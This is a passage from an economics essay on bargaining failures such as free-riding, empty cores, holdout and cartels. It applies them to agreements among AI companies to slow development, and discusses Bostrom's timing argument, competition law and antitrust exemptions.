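In some equilibria, exactly three people join. None of the three would leave, since that would end the deal, and none of the other five would join. But there are 56 possible groups of three, every neighbour would rather be among the five who stay out, and nothing singles out one group. When people in the same position can't coordinate, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. There are two of these. In one, nobody joins. In the other, each person joins with probability p, set so that joining and staying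 out are equally good.

Joining matters to a neighbour only in two cases. If exactly two of the other seven join, a third person makes the deal possible and gains ⅓. If n others join and n is at least 3, the deal would have happened anyway, and joining just costs a share of 2/(n + 1). These balance when

⅓ P(2) = ½ P(3) + ⅖ P(4) + ⅓ P(5) + 2/7 P(6) + ¼ P(7),

where P(n) is the probability that exactly n of the other seven join. By the binomial formula, P(n) is the number of ways to choose n people from seven, times p<sup>n</sup>(1 − p)<sup>7−n</sup>. The solution is p ≈ 0.237. At that value a neighbour faces these odds:

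| How many of the other seven join | Probability | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 47.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.8% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 1.0% | about 0.67 | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding gives about 0.216 for joining and 0.216 for staying out, which confirms the solution. The probability that at least three of all eight join is

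1 − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup> − 8p(1 − p)<sup>7</sup> − 28p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.115 − 0.286 − 0.310 ≈ 0.29.

The deal would leave the neighbours 6 points better off between them, and it fails 71% of the time.

Larger groups can do far worse. If 80 people each lose 0.1, the total harm is still 8, but 21 of them have to join before the harm they avoid exceeds what they pay, and the twenty-first gains less than 0.005 by making the deal possible. In the mixed equilibrium, each person joins with a probability below 2%, and the chance of a deal is below one in a trillion.

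Dixit and Olson find results in their model that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium among the eight neighbours also disappears if going to the meeting costs each of them more than about 0.035. No positive p then makes joining worthwhile, and the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is for everyone to stay at home.

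Real people seem to be less calculating than the theory assumes. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment on Dixit and Olson's game in which the players fell short of full efficiency but did better than the theory predicts. The 29% forecast for eight neighbours therefore looks too low, and the one in a trillion for 80 much too low, but each neighbour still has a reason to stay at home.

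### A contract that everyone must sign

A defender of Coase can reply that the neighbours have chosen a bad contract. Suppose the deal takes effect only if all eight sign and each pays just over ¼. Nobody can then enjoy the truce without paying. Each neighbour gains nearly ¾ by signing and nothing by refusing, so all of them sign.

This works for the same reason as C's joint contract with the companies and has the same weakness. If one neighbour refuses, the other seven would still gain about 5 from a deal without her, so she may well expect them to replace the old contract with a new one. They can prevent this only by binding themselves beforehand, and a neighbour can also decline to join an agreement to do that.

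In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen present a model in which two people who are free to contract always reach an efficient outcome, whether or not they have to take part in the negotiation. When there are more than two people and participation is voluntary, every consistent equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. Game 2 already has three people, and the company that waits for C to pay its rival behaves much like the neighbour who stays at home.

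Segal finds that denying the benefit to people who do not pay can restore efficiency, as long as the seller can make firm offers and keep non-payers out. This may work less well if people can come back later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give examples in which some people stay away while others pay for a shared facility, and those who stayed away negotiate for access once it exists. Exclusion cannot help the neighbours of a chemical plant, because nobody can withhold the plant's safety from those who do not pay.

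Contracts that need every signature also become more likely to fail as the group grows. Segal supposes that each person has a small chance of failing to answer, perhaps because a letter is lost. If that chance is 1%, all eight neighbours will reply about 92% of the time, but a thousand neighbours will all reply only about once in 23,000 attempts. The organisers can allow for lost letters by requiring, say, only 950 of the thousand signatures, but then any one signature is unlikely to decide the outcome, so people again have a reason to stay out.

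Giving the neighbours a collective legal right to stop the race does not always help either, because the companies may be able to buy it from them one at a time. Suppose the companies may open untested plants if at least five of the eight neighbours sign waivers, and they offer 0.1 to each neighbour who signs. A neighbour who expects the others to sign can't stop the race by refusing, and would only lose 0.1. All eight signing is therefore an equilibrium, in which the companies pay 0.8 to gain 2 and do 8 worth of harm. Segal discusses similar cases, including voters who sell their votes to someone who then carries out an inefficient policy. If each neighbour had a veto instead, each would demand at least 1, and the companies could not afford to race.

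### Deals that another group can undo

Even after everyone joins an agreement, some of them may do better by leaving together and making a smaller deal. In game theory, the core is the set of agreements that no group could improve on by leaving. The core is empty for Arrow's three workers, because two of them can always gain by forming a new pair.

Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, study the problem for people who harm one another. In the version later economists usually tell, each of three neighbours has a bag of rubbish and must dump it in somebody's yard. Any two can agree to dump theirs on the third, who has only one bag to dump on them. For no pair to gain by leaving an agreement among all three, each pair would have to end up with at most one bag between them, so the three together could have at most 1½. But there are three bags to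 dump, so some pair always gains by leaving.

Aivazian and Callen (1981), in *The Coase theorem and the empty core*, built an example that is closer to paying for restraint. Factories A and B make smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. The law allows the smoke, so C has to pay if it wants the factories to close. These are the profits that each firm or group can earn in a given period:

| Who works together | Profit |
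|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The firms earn most if all three agree to close the factories and share the laundry's profit. Suppose they give $4,750 to A, $9,750 to B and $25,500 to C. B and C get $35,250 between them but could earn $36,000 without A, so they leave and take, say, $10,000 and $26,000. A is left with $3,000. A and B now have $13,000 but could earn $15,000 together, so B leaves C. C is back at $24,000 and can win over one of the factories with a better offer.

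No other division would stop this. A and B would need at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These amounts total $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need $41,000 in all, but they have only $40,000.

If the law made the factories liable for their smoke, the same closure would be stable. The smoke costs the laundry $16,000, and the factories could earn only $15,000 together, so they could never buy permission to reopen. This contradicts the second claim of the Coase theorem, because legal rights determine whether the firms can settle on the efficient outcome.

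In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core: A Comment*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He worked out what would happen if the pairs kept replacing one another and split each gain equally. The firms' average profits would soon settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. Each firm would earn more from the three-way deal above, and all three can see this in advance.

They could therefore write a contract with penalties. In Coase's version, a factory that reopens pays the laundry $10,000 per period, and the laundry pays $20,000 to one factory if it makes a separate deal with the other. A pair that can gain only $750 by leaving will then stay. Coase thought it peculiar to assume that anyone may break a contract at will, and his complaint seems fair. The arrangement is unstable because the firms are free to leave, and they have good reason to give up that freedom.

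Coase also thought it was not worthwhile to study a world without transaction costs in such detail. Robson (2012) argues in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* that these costs can make a deal more stable. If every new agreement in the laundry example costs its members $2,000 in total, whether two firms sign it or three, the full group has $38,000 to divide. It can give A $4,000, B $9,000 and C $25,000, and no pair can then do better by leaving. But the effect depends on how costs grow with the number of parties. Guzzini and Palestrini report that Aivazian and Callen answered Coase in 2003 with a case in which costs rise steeply as more people join, which makes a stable agreement harder to find. Guzzini and Palestrini also include the damage to a firm's reputation each time it breaks a deal. If this damage is large enough, a three-way agreement will last once the firms have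 made it, but they may never make it.

Game 2 has a non-empty core. A and B get 6 between them by racing. If C makes a separate deal with one company, paying it to hold back while the other races, that pair gets −3. The three possible pairs therefore need 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 in total, and the truce provides 4, which is more than enough. An empty core is a risk when small groups can capture most of the benefit of a general agreement, but that is no reason to expect every attempt to buy restraint to fail.

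### Waiting for someone else to pay

Bargaining can also stall when everyone knows everyone else's payoffs and talking costs nothing. In *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995) study a seller with one object, such as a patent, that several rival firms want. A firm that fails to get the object suffers a loss that depends on which rival does.

In one example, a seller has a patent that three firms could buy. Firms 1 and 2 would each lose heavily if firm 3 bought it, but only 1 unit if the other bought it. Firm 3 loses nothing if either of them buys it. In each round the seller meets one firm at random and can make it an offer, and no sale is possible after the final round. Close to the deadline, firms 1 and 2 will pay a high price because there is a real danger that firm 3 will buy the patent. Earlier on, each prefers to wait, since the other may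 buy the patent first so that it doesn't have to.

If the harm from firm 3 is more than about 3.5, the seller makes no acceptable offer until the last three rounds, even in a negotiation of a thousand rounds. The seller also has a 1 in 27 chance of meeting firm 3 in all of the last three rounds and selling to it in the end. Without the externalities, this delay would not occur, and in a long negotiation the firm that valued the patent most would almost certainly get it. Delay can also occur without a deadline, as in *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995), where long waits can alternate with short bursts of activity.

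Two towns downwind of the same untested plant would be in much the same position as firms 1 and 2. Each would pay to stop the plant if it had to, but would rather the other paid. In a race, each may still be waiting for the other to pay when the plant opens.

### Paying under threat

The Coase theorem predicts that C and the companies will make a deal, but not at what price. Under a joint contract, any total payment between 2 and 8 would leave all three better off than the race. If the companies can commit to a final offer, they will ask for nearly 8, and C will be hardly better off than in the race.

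*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how much a determined seller can extract in this way. Suppose each of three countries would gain 2 from owning a certain weapon and would lose 5 if either of the others owned it. The seller asks each country for just under 5 and promises to keep the weapon if all of them pay. If one refuses, the seller will give the weapon to another. Each country pays because it would lose 5 by refusing. The seller collects almost 15 for keeping the weapon, compared with at most about 7 for selling it.

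Each buyer pays an amount that Jehiel and colleagues call its worst fear. The countries can't avoid paying by staying away from the sale, since the harm would reach them anyway. They would all be better off if none took part, but then any one of them could gain by going back and buying the weapon cheaply. If they can pay one another, they may all keep refusing, but for any such pact that the seller foresees, there is a scheme that would tempt some members to break it.

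The case that prompted the paper was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from countries that had no use for the weapons themselves. In 1994 the United States gave $350 million in economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled debts of about $900 million. This fits the prediction that a seller can earn money by not selling. It is weaker evidence that a threat produced the payments, because Ukraine had good reason to give up the arsenal anyway. One estimate put the cost of keeping it working at more than $5 billion a year.

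The model also relies on a seller who will carry out the threat whatever happens. A company that would prefer to race, as in Game 2, can make a credible threat without that commitment, but C may not be able to tell it from a company that is bluffing because it would lose money by racing. If A and B are really playing Game 1, they would sign an enforced truce without being paid. But once they learn that C is willing to pay, they have a reason to act as though they were playing Game 2.

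### Outsiders who cannot bargain

All these deals depend on the people in danger being able to make an offer, and some of them can't. A small child cannot sign a contract, and someone who has not heard of the plant will not try to make a deal. People who are not yet born can't pay, threaten or promise anything.

Suppose that of the 8 points of harm in Game 2, C bears 1.5 and the other 6.5 falls on people who will live beside the contaminated sites in fifty years. A joint contract still costs just over 2. C will pay no more than 1.5, so there is no deal, although the future residents would gladly have paid the rest. The deal fails because the people with the most at stake are absent from the negotiation, not because anyone is free-riding, so better contracts would not fix it.

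Later residents may still be protected by luck. If C bore 3 of the 8 points, C would buy the truce out of self-interest, and later residents would get the other 5 points of protection free. Future people are therefore safest when the danger also threatens someone alive who is rich enough to pay for its removal. When a danger builds up slowly and does most of its damage after everyone now living has died, no one alive stands to lose enough to pay.

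Someone else could pay the racers on the outsiders' behalf. A charity might do so out of concern for the outsiders, or a government might borrow the money and leave later taxpayers to repay it. Neither is a bargain in Coase's sense, because the charity depends on its donors' generosity and the loan commits people who never agreed to it.

Segal notes that when a contract affects people who take no part in it, efficiency among those who sign has no moral weight of its own. Those affected could be the final customers of two merging firms, or people who needed the new compound early but whom nobody consulted when C paid the companies to slow down.

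### Racing in order to be paid to stop

Paying racers may also attract new ones. Economists argued over this in the 1970s, when critics of the Coase theorem pointed out that people might start doing harm, or threaten to, just to be paid.

Suppose a third company, D, could build an untested plant near C at a cost of 3 and earn 2 by opening it. D would lose 1 overall, so it has no reason to build. But once D has built the plant, it can't recover the 3, so it will open the plant to earn 2 unless someone pays it more not to. If opening the plant would harm C by 4, C will pay up to 4 to keep it shut. At a price of 3.5, D makes a profit of 0.5 from a plant that never operates, and C has paid to remove a danger that D created only because it expected to be paid.

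The scheme fails if C can hold the price to just over 2, because D would not recover the cost of building. The incentive to start a race therefore depends on how much of the gain the racers usually capture. It is strongest when outsiders are frightened and known to be rich.

C might announce that it will pay only A and B and never a newcomer. But once D has built its plant, C would lose 4 by keeping that promise and only a little over 2 by breaking it, so D may well expect C to break it.

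D may even find racing itself worthwhile. While A and B were racing, there was little business left for a third company. If C pays both of them to wait, D can open first and take the customers they would have had. Suppose this raises D's earnings from 2 to 6. D now gains 3 by building and racing. Once the plant is built, D would want more than 6 to keep it shut, but C would pay no more than 4. C's payments to A and B have made room for a third company that C can't afford to stop. A contract binds only those who sign it, so C's agreement can last only as long as other companies find it too hard or too expensive to enter.

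## Agreements that help racers and harm outsiders

In Game 3, two companies escape their prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to go slow, so a patient waits longer for a medicine. A price cartel has the same structure. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and each can charge either 4 or 6. Customers buy 12 units in total if the lower price is 4, and 8 if it is 6. They all buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices match.

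The table gives A's profit, B's profit and the consumer surplus, in that order. (The surplus figures assume that demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a price of 10.)

| | B charges 6 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 6** | 16, 16, 16 | 0, 24, 36 |
| **A charges 4** | 24, 0, 36 | 12, 12, 36 |

Each firm earns most by charging 4, whatever the other charges, so without an agreement both charge 4 and each earns 12. If they can enforce a price of 6, each earns 16. Their customers lose 20, but the firms together gain only 8. Nobody gains the other 12, because the firms stop making four units that were worth more to buyers than they cost to make.

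Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, give the example of a cartel of the world's five largest producers of lysine, an animal feed additive. One member said on tape, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." The cartel doubled the price of lysine for several years and overcharged buyers by an estimated $140 million.

Game theorists would say that the lysine producers cooperated, meaning only that each made the choice the others wanted, with no praise implied. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means staying silent, although if the prisoners are guilty, everyone else would rather they confessed. Competition authorities deliberately put cartel members in the same position by offering lenient treatment to the first one that confesses.

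A and B are as eager to sign in Game 1, where the truce protects C, as in Game 3, where it harms C, so we can't tell from their eagerness which game they are playing. Similarly, AI companies that ask to slow down together may fear a catastrophe or may want to spend less on research. We can tell whether the rest of us should welcome their agreement only from evidence about how it affects people outside the companies.

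### Whether harm to outsiders deters collusion

Racers might hesitate to make an agreement that they know will hurt someone. Johnsen and Kvaløy tested this with 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round a player got 40 if both cooperated, 25 if both defected, 50 for defecting alone and 12 for cooperating alone. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. After each match the computer re-paired the players, and each session ran for at least 31 matches.

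Even selfish players can cooperate in this game. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again, you can expect 160 from a match by always cooperating, but only 125 by defecting at once (50 in the first round and 25 in each of three more).

Half the students played only this game. For the other half, each defection also sent 25 to the student organisation, whose services are open to all students whether or not they have contributed. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation thus raised the two players' combined earnings from 50 to 80 but cut the organisation's from 50 to nothing, so the total fell from 100 to 80. A player who valued each unit for the organisation at more than 0.3 of a unit for themselves would have preferred mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The instructions labelled the choices A and B and did not mention collusion.

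| Share of choices that were cooperative | No outsider | Cooperation costs the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first match | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds of the first match | 44% | 23% |
| First rounds of all matches | 49% | 57% |
| All rounds of all matches | 37% | 48% |

At first, students whose cooperation hurt the organisation cooperated less than the others, by a statistically significant 20 points in the opening round. But they soon caught up with the others and then overtook them. After adjusting for the players' characteristics and the length of matches, Johnsen and Kvaløy found no real difference in the first ten matches and a difference of 21 points in the last eleven. Experienced pairs also kept cooperating for longer when it came at the organisation's expense.

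Theories of social preferences differ on whether harm to an outsider makes collusion harder. If people care about how payoffs are distributed or how large the total is, harm to the organisation should make collusion harder. If they care mainly about repaying kind and unkind acts, harm to a passive outsider needn't matter, since the outsider has done nothing to repay. Theories of group ties predict easier collusion, because an outsider who would gain from a split between two partners can draw them closer together.

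Johnsen and Kvaløy prefer an explanation of the last sort, borrowed from the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt. Suppose a player cares about their own payoff plus *a* times their partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 40 + 40*a* and defecting is worth 50 + 12*a*, so the player cooperates even in a single round if *a* is above about 0.36. On Malmendier and Schmidt's account, *a* rises when a partner behaves better than expected. Players who know that cooperation hurts the organisation expect less cooperation, so they give more weight to the payoff of a partner who cooperates anyway.

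This explains why cooperation starts low and then rises, but it fits the later matches less well. In the last eleven matches, the students whose cooperation hurt the organisation were still 16 points more likely to cooperate in the first round. Players got a new partner each match, so they couldn't yet feel grateful to that partner. They had also seen plenty of cooperation by then, so it should no longer have been a pleasant surprise.

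The groups may simply have developed different habits. Each group of 20 students played only among themselves, and each version of the game had only three groups. The statistical tests allow for similarity among each student's own choices, but not among the choices of students in the same group. In the journal version, *Conspiracy against the Public* (2021), Johnsen and Kvaløy make the weaker claim that experienced players cooperate at least as much when cooperation harms the public as when it doesn't. The data support this better than the claim that harming outsiders strengthens collusion.

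Other experiments, which Johnsen and Kvaløy summarise, had mixed results. James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis studied people who had to coordinate with each other once, with consequences for a third person. Players gave up some money to avoid doing great harm, but ignored the harm when avoiding it cost them too much. In one bribery experiment, people offered fewer bribes when bribery did more damage to the public. In another, bribery relationships developed over time despite the damage. People seem to care most about harming outsiders when they first deal with each other, so this concern may do less to restrain price cartels and AI companies, which deal with each other for years.

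The experiment did not measure how firms or states behave. The outsider was an organisation that also served the students, and they hurt it only by withholding a gift, which may feel quite different from causing an injury. The students could not talk to each other. Unlike the students, a company's managers answer to shareholders, who may press them to collude, and to courts, which may punish them for it. Still, the experiment gives outsiders a reason not to rely on racers' reluctance to hurt them, since the students' reluctance wore off within an hour.

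### What a slowdown costs the people it protects

Slowing AI may protect outsiders from a catastrophe but also delay new medicines, cheaper services and other benefits. The same outsider may then be in the position of both the neighbour in Game 1 and the patient in Game 3, and so both gain and lose from the truce.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) calculates what people alive today would lose if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) were delayed. He leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

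The simplest version of the argument is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x can be as high as 97%. Nearly all of this depends on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

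A more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, while people keep dying of other causes. A simple version of the calculation follows from these assumptions. Let P be the current risk of a launch and k the rate at which it shrinks each year. One more year of waiting gives everyone a year of ordinary life, plus 1,400kP expected years from the safer launch. It also gives each person a 1 in 40 chance of dying first, which costs 1,400/40 = 35 years if the launch would have gone well. The gain and the loss are equal when

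1 + 1,400kP = 35(1 − P), or P = 34/(35 + 1,400k).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it is below. The results for a starting risk of 50% are:

| How much the risk falls each year | Launch when the risk is | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (at once) | 0 |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 |

The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and most of his best delays are shorter than ten years. They get longer if people care less about the distant future or are averse to risking their lives, and shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

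Bostrom also argues that a pause would do the most good once a system capable of superintelligence exists. Researchers could then test the system itself instead of guessing about it, so for some months they would make unusually fast progress on safety. He therefore favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

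This may be good advice for a single decision-maker, but it is harder for racers to follow. Racers are probably most tempted to break a truce just before deployment, when the prize is close and a small lead may decide who gets it. Bostrom recognises part of this difficulty. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a leader that uses its lead to take extra precautions, and notes that present leads are only a few months. If the United States and China were almost level, Bostrom thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

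### Who wants to wait

The calculation depends heavily on how many people die during a delay. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, treated as a constant risk, means that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is only about 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. Most people alive today are young enough that a short delay is unlikely to kill them. With the lower death rate, and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. (The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so this is too strict for a very long delay.)

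Outsiders also have conflicting interests, which the averages don't show. On the same assumptions, someone with a 20% chance of dying this year would accept a launch risk of up to about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so they lose nothing by waiting for now and should prefer to wait as long as the risk keeps falling. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

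Even if the racers cared only about these people, no truce could be best for all of them. In Game 3, some patients would rather get the medicine untested tomorrow, while others would rather wait ten years for a tested one.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects this approach. He objects first that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Many people care about their descendants, who would lose everything through extinction but very little through a delay. Bostrom made this argument himself in earlier work, and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction.

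Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model. He thinks most would probably refuse even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

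The first objection is the strongest, because it changes the answer without disputing any of Bostrom's numbers. The second is less decisive, because people turn down strange gambles for many reasons, and someone who is dying may think differently about this one. The objection about consent also applies to a delay, since nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to one. However, people can end a pause if they come to regret it but can't reverse an extinction.

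Bostrom says that his analysis implies no particular policy on its own, and he does not claim to have shown that anyone should speed up. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. Computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. In each case, outsiders would bear the harm of the delay without getting the safety that was supposed to justify it.

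### What competition law allows

Courts and regulators already have to tell useful agreements between competitors from harmful ones. In the United States, the main law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, even if the prices were reasonable, but they judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

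Joint work on safety standards usually has a good chance of being found lawful under the rule of reason. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies that rule to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as attack signatures, but not prices, output or business plans. It also doesn't settle whether AI companies may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

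A limit on the pace of research is much riskier for the companies. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see such a limit as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections only partly cover it. Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of their paying subscribers. If the subscribers' complaint is right, they are in the same position as the patient in Game 3.

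Unlike a price cartel, a slowdown in research could free up computing power for customers. The cartel in the table above cuts sales from 12 units to 8. In Gan's model, the labs' best common rule would raise customers' share of computing power from 45% to about 95%, though they would wait years longer for better models. The model contains no prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Gan concludes that authorities have grounds to distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

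### Whether AI companies need an exemption

In September 2026, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on pace. Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed versions of the idea within hours. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to get an exemption through Congress. Koenig (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators.

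Officials were sceptical of the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

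Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't forbid genuine cooperation on safety anyway. This is convincing for ordinary testing, which a company can do by itself. It is less convincing for the speed of a race, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and removes only part of the danger. If the danger is as large as the companies say, they need to agree on speed, but that is the kind of agreement they can be least sure is legal.

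Companies also lack up-to-date general guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and the department announced in February 2026 that the two agencies were seeking comments on a replacement. By October the department was reportedly considering new guidance, and the acting head of its antitrust division had offered to meet any leading lab with a concern. Companies can already ask the department to review a proposed agreement before they carry it out. If the review is favourable, the department will say it has no present plan to sue, but private plaintiffs still could.

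Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. Labs can follow all of this advice while sharing safety test results, but a pacing agreement would require each lab to give up its own decision about speed.

### Cartels in the public interest

European law gives companies more room to argue that an agreement serves the public. Schinkel and Tóth (2016), in *Balancing the Public Interest-Defense in Cartel Offenses*, explain how this works and why it often fails. American authorities resist setting wider public benefits against a restraint on competition, but the European Union may exempt an agreement that improves production or promotes progress. In a 2014 paper on sustainability, the Dutch competition authority set out four conditions:

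- The benefits are objective and clearly visible.
- Consumers get a fair share of them, enough to make up for the harm from reduced competition.
- The restriction is necessary to achieve the benefits.
- Enough competition remains in the market.

In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because it judged that the energy savings outweighed the loss of competition. The Dutch competition authority objected to a plan among energy companies to close five coal-fired power stations, which supplied about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. It expected electricity prices to rise and the companies' unused carbon dioxide permits to pass to other polluters, who would emit more.

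The authority also considered an agreement among Dutch farmers, meat processors and supermarkets to replace ordinary chicken with meat from birds that had lived in better conditions. It counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it. Its survey found that shoppers would pay an average of €0.82 more per kilo for the improvement, while the price would rise by €1.46, so it concluded that consumers would lose.

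Schinkel and Tóth model an exemption as a kind of private tax. The firms raise their price and spend part of the proceeds on a public good, such as cleaner air, which has to compensate their customers for paying more. Suppose Ann buys 10 units and values the cleaner air at 3, while Ben buys 2 units and values it at 12. If the price rises by 1 and both buy as much as before, Ann pays 10 more and Ben pays 2 more. Together they pay 12 more for air they value at 15, so the average customer gains, although Ann loses 7. European courts look at the average customer, so they could accept this. But if there are three customers like Ann for every one like Ben, those four pay 32 more for air they value at 21, so the average customer loses and the exemption fails.

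Schinkel and Tóth think the second case is more common, because people who buy a lot of a product often care relatively little about the public good that comes with it. Raising the price further to pay for more clean air also increases the compensation these buyers need. Some people who were already paying for cleaner air will stop once the firms do it for them. To check whether customers are better off overall, an authority would need to know everyone's preferences in detail, which Schinkel and Tóth consider prohibitively demanding.

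Only part of this criticism applies to AI. Schinkel and Tóth deliberately leave out cases in which producing less is the benefit, as when fishing companies agree to catch fewer fish. A slowdown in AI research belongs with those cases. The delay itself would lower the risk, so the labs would not need to raise prices and spend the proceeds on safety. Their customers would also be among the people saved from a catastrophe, which makes the condition about consumers easier to meet.

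Regulators would still struggle to get the information they need, and the problem may be worse with AI. The Dutch authority could ask shoppers what they would pay for better chicken, but a regulator couldn't use a survey to find out how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI, and experts disagree enormously about it. The AI companies know more than any regulator does, but they have a stake in the answer.

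The focus on consumers causes a separate problem when the victims are not customers. The neighbour in Game 1 may never buy the compound the two plants make. If the truce raised the compound's price even slightly, an authority that counted only customers would have to forbid the truce, although it saves the neighbour 8 points. The same authority would be right to forbid the truce in Game 3, where the patient is a customer and gains nothing from the delay.

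An exemption that covered research speed but left prices and sales under ordinary competition law would at least make a disguised cartel easier to notice. Labs that slowed their research for safety would still have reason to compete for customers with their existing models. If they raised prices together, or left computing power idle instead of using it for customers or safety research, the authority would have good reason to suspect a motive other than safety.

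## Rules that bind people who did not consent

A competition authority can stop racers from signing a truce they want. In Game 2 the companies don't want a truce, so if C can't afford to pay them, the race will end only if somebody with power over the companies makes them slow down. But a government that can impose a truce on unwilling companies can also impose one on an unwilling patient, as in Game 3.

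### What a veto costs

One safeguard is to give everybody a veto. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this for parliaments in 1896. According to *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023), he wanted members to vote on each public project together with the taxes to pay for it, and to go ahead only if all or nearly all approved. Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of sharing the cost that leaves everyone better off. He took failure to find one as the only possible proof that the project isn't worth having. He expected governments to do more under this rule, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they knew they would never pay more than they had accepted.

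Suppose the harm in Game 2 falls on eight neighbours, who each lose 1 if both companies race. A bill requires both companies to finish their tests, taxes each neighbour 0.3 and divides the 2.4 between the companies. Each company then gets 3.2 instead of 3, and each neighbour loses 0.3 instead of 1, so all ten have a reason to vote for it. The tax also solves the problem that made the neighbours' voluntary deal fail, because no neighbour can benefit from the truce without paying.

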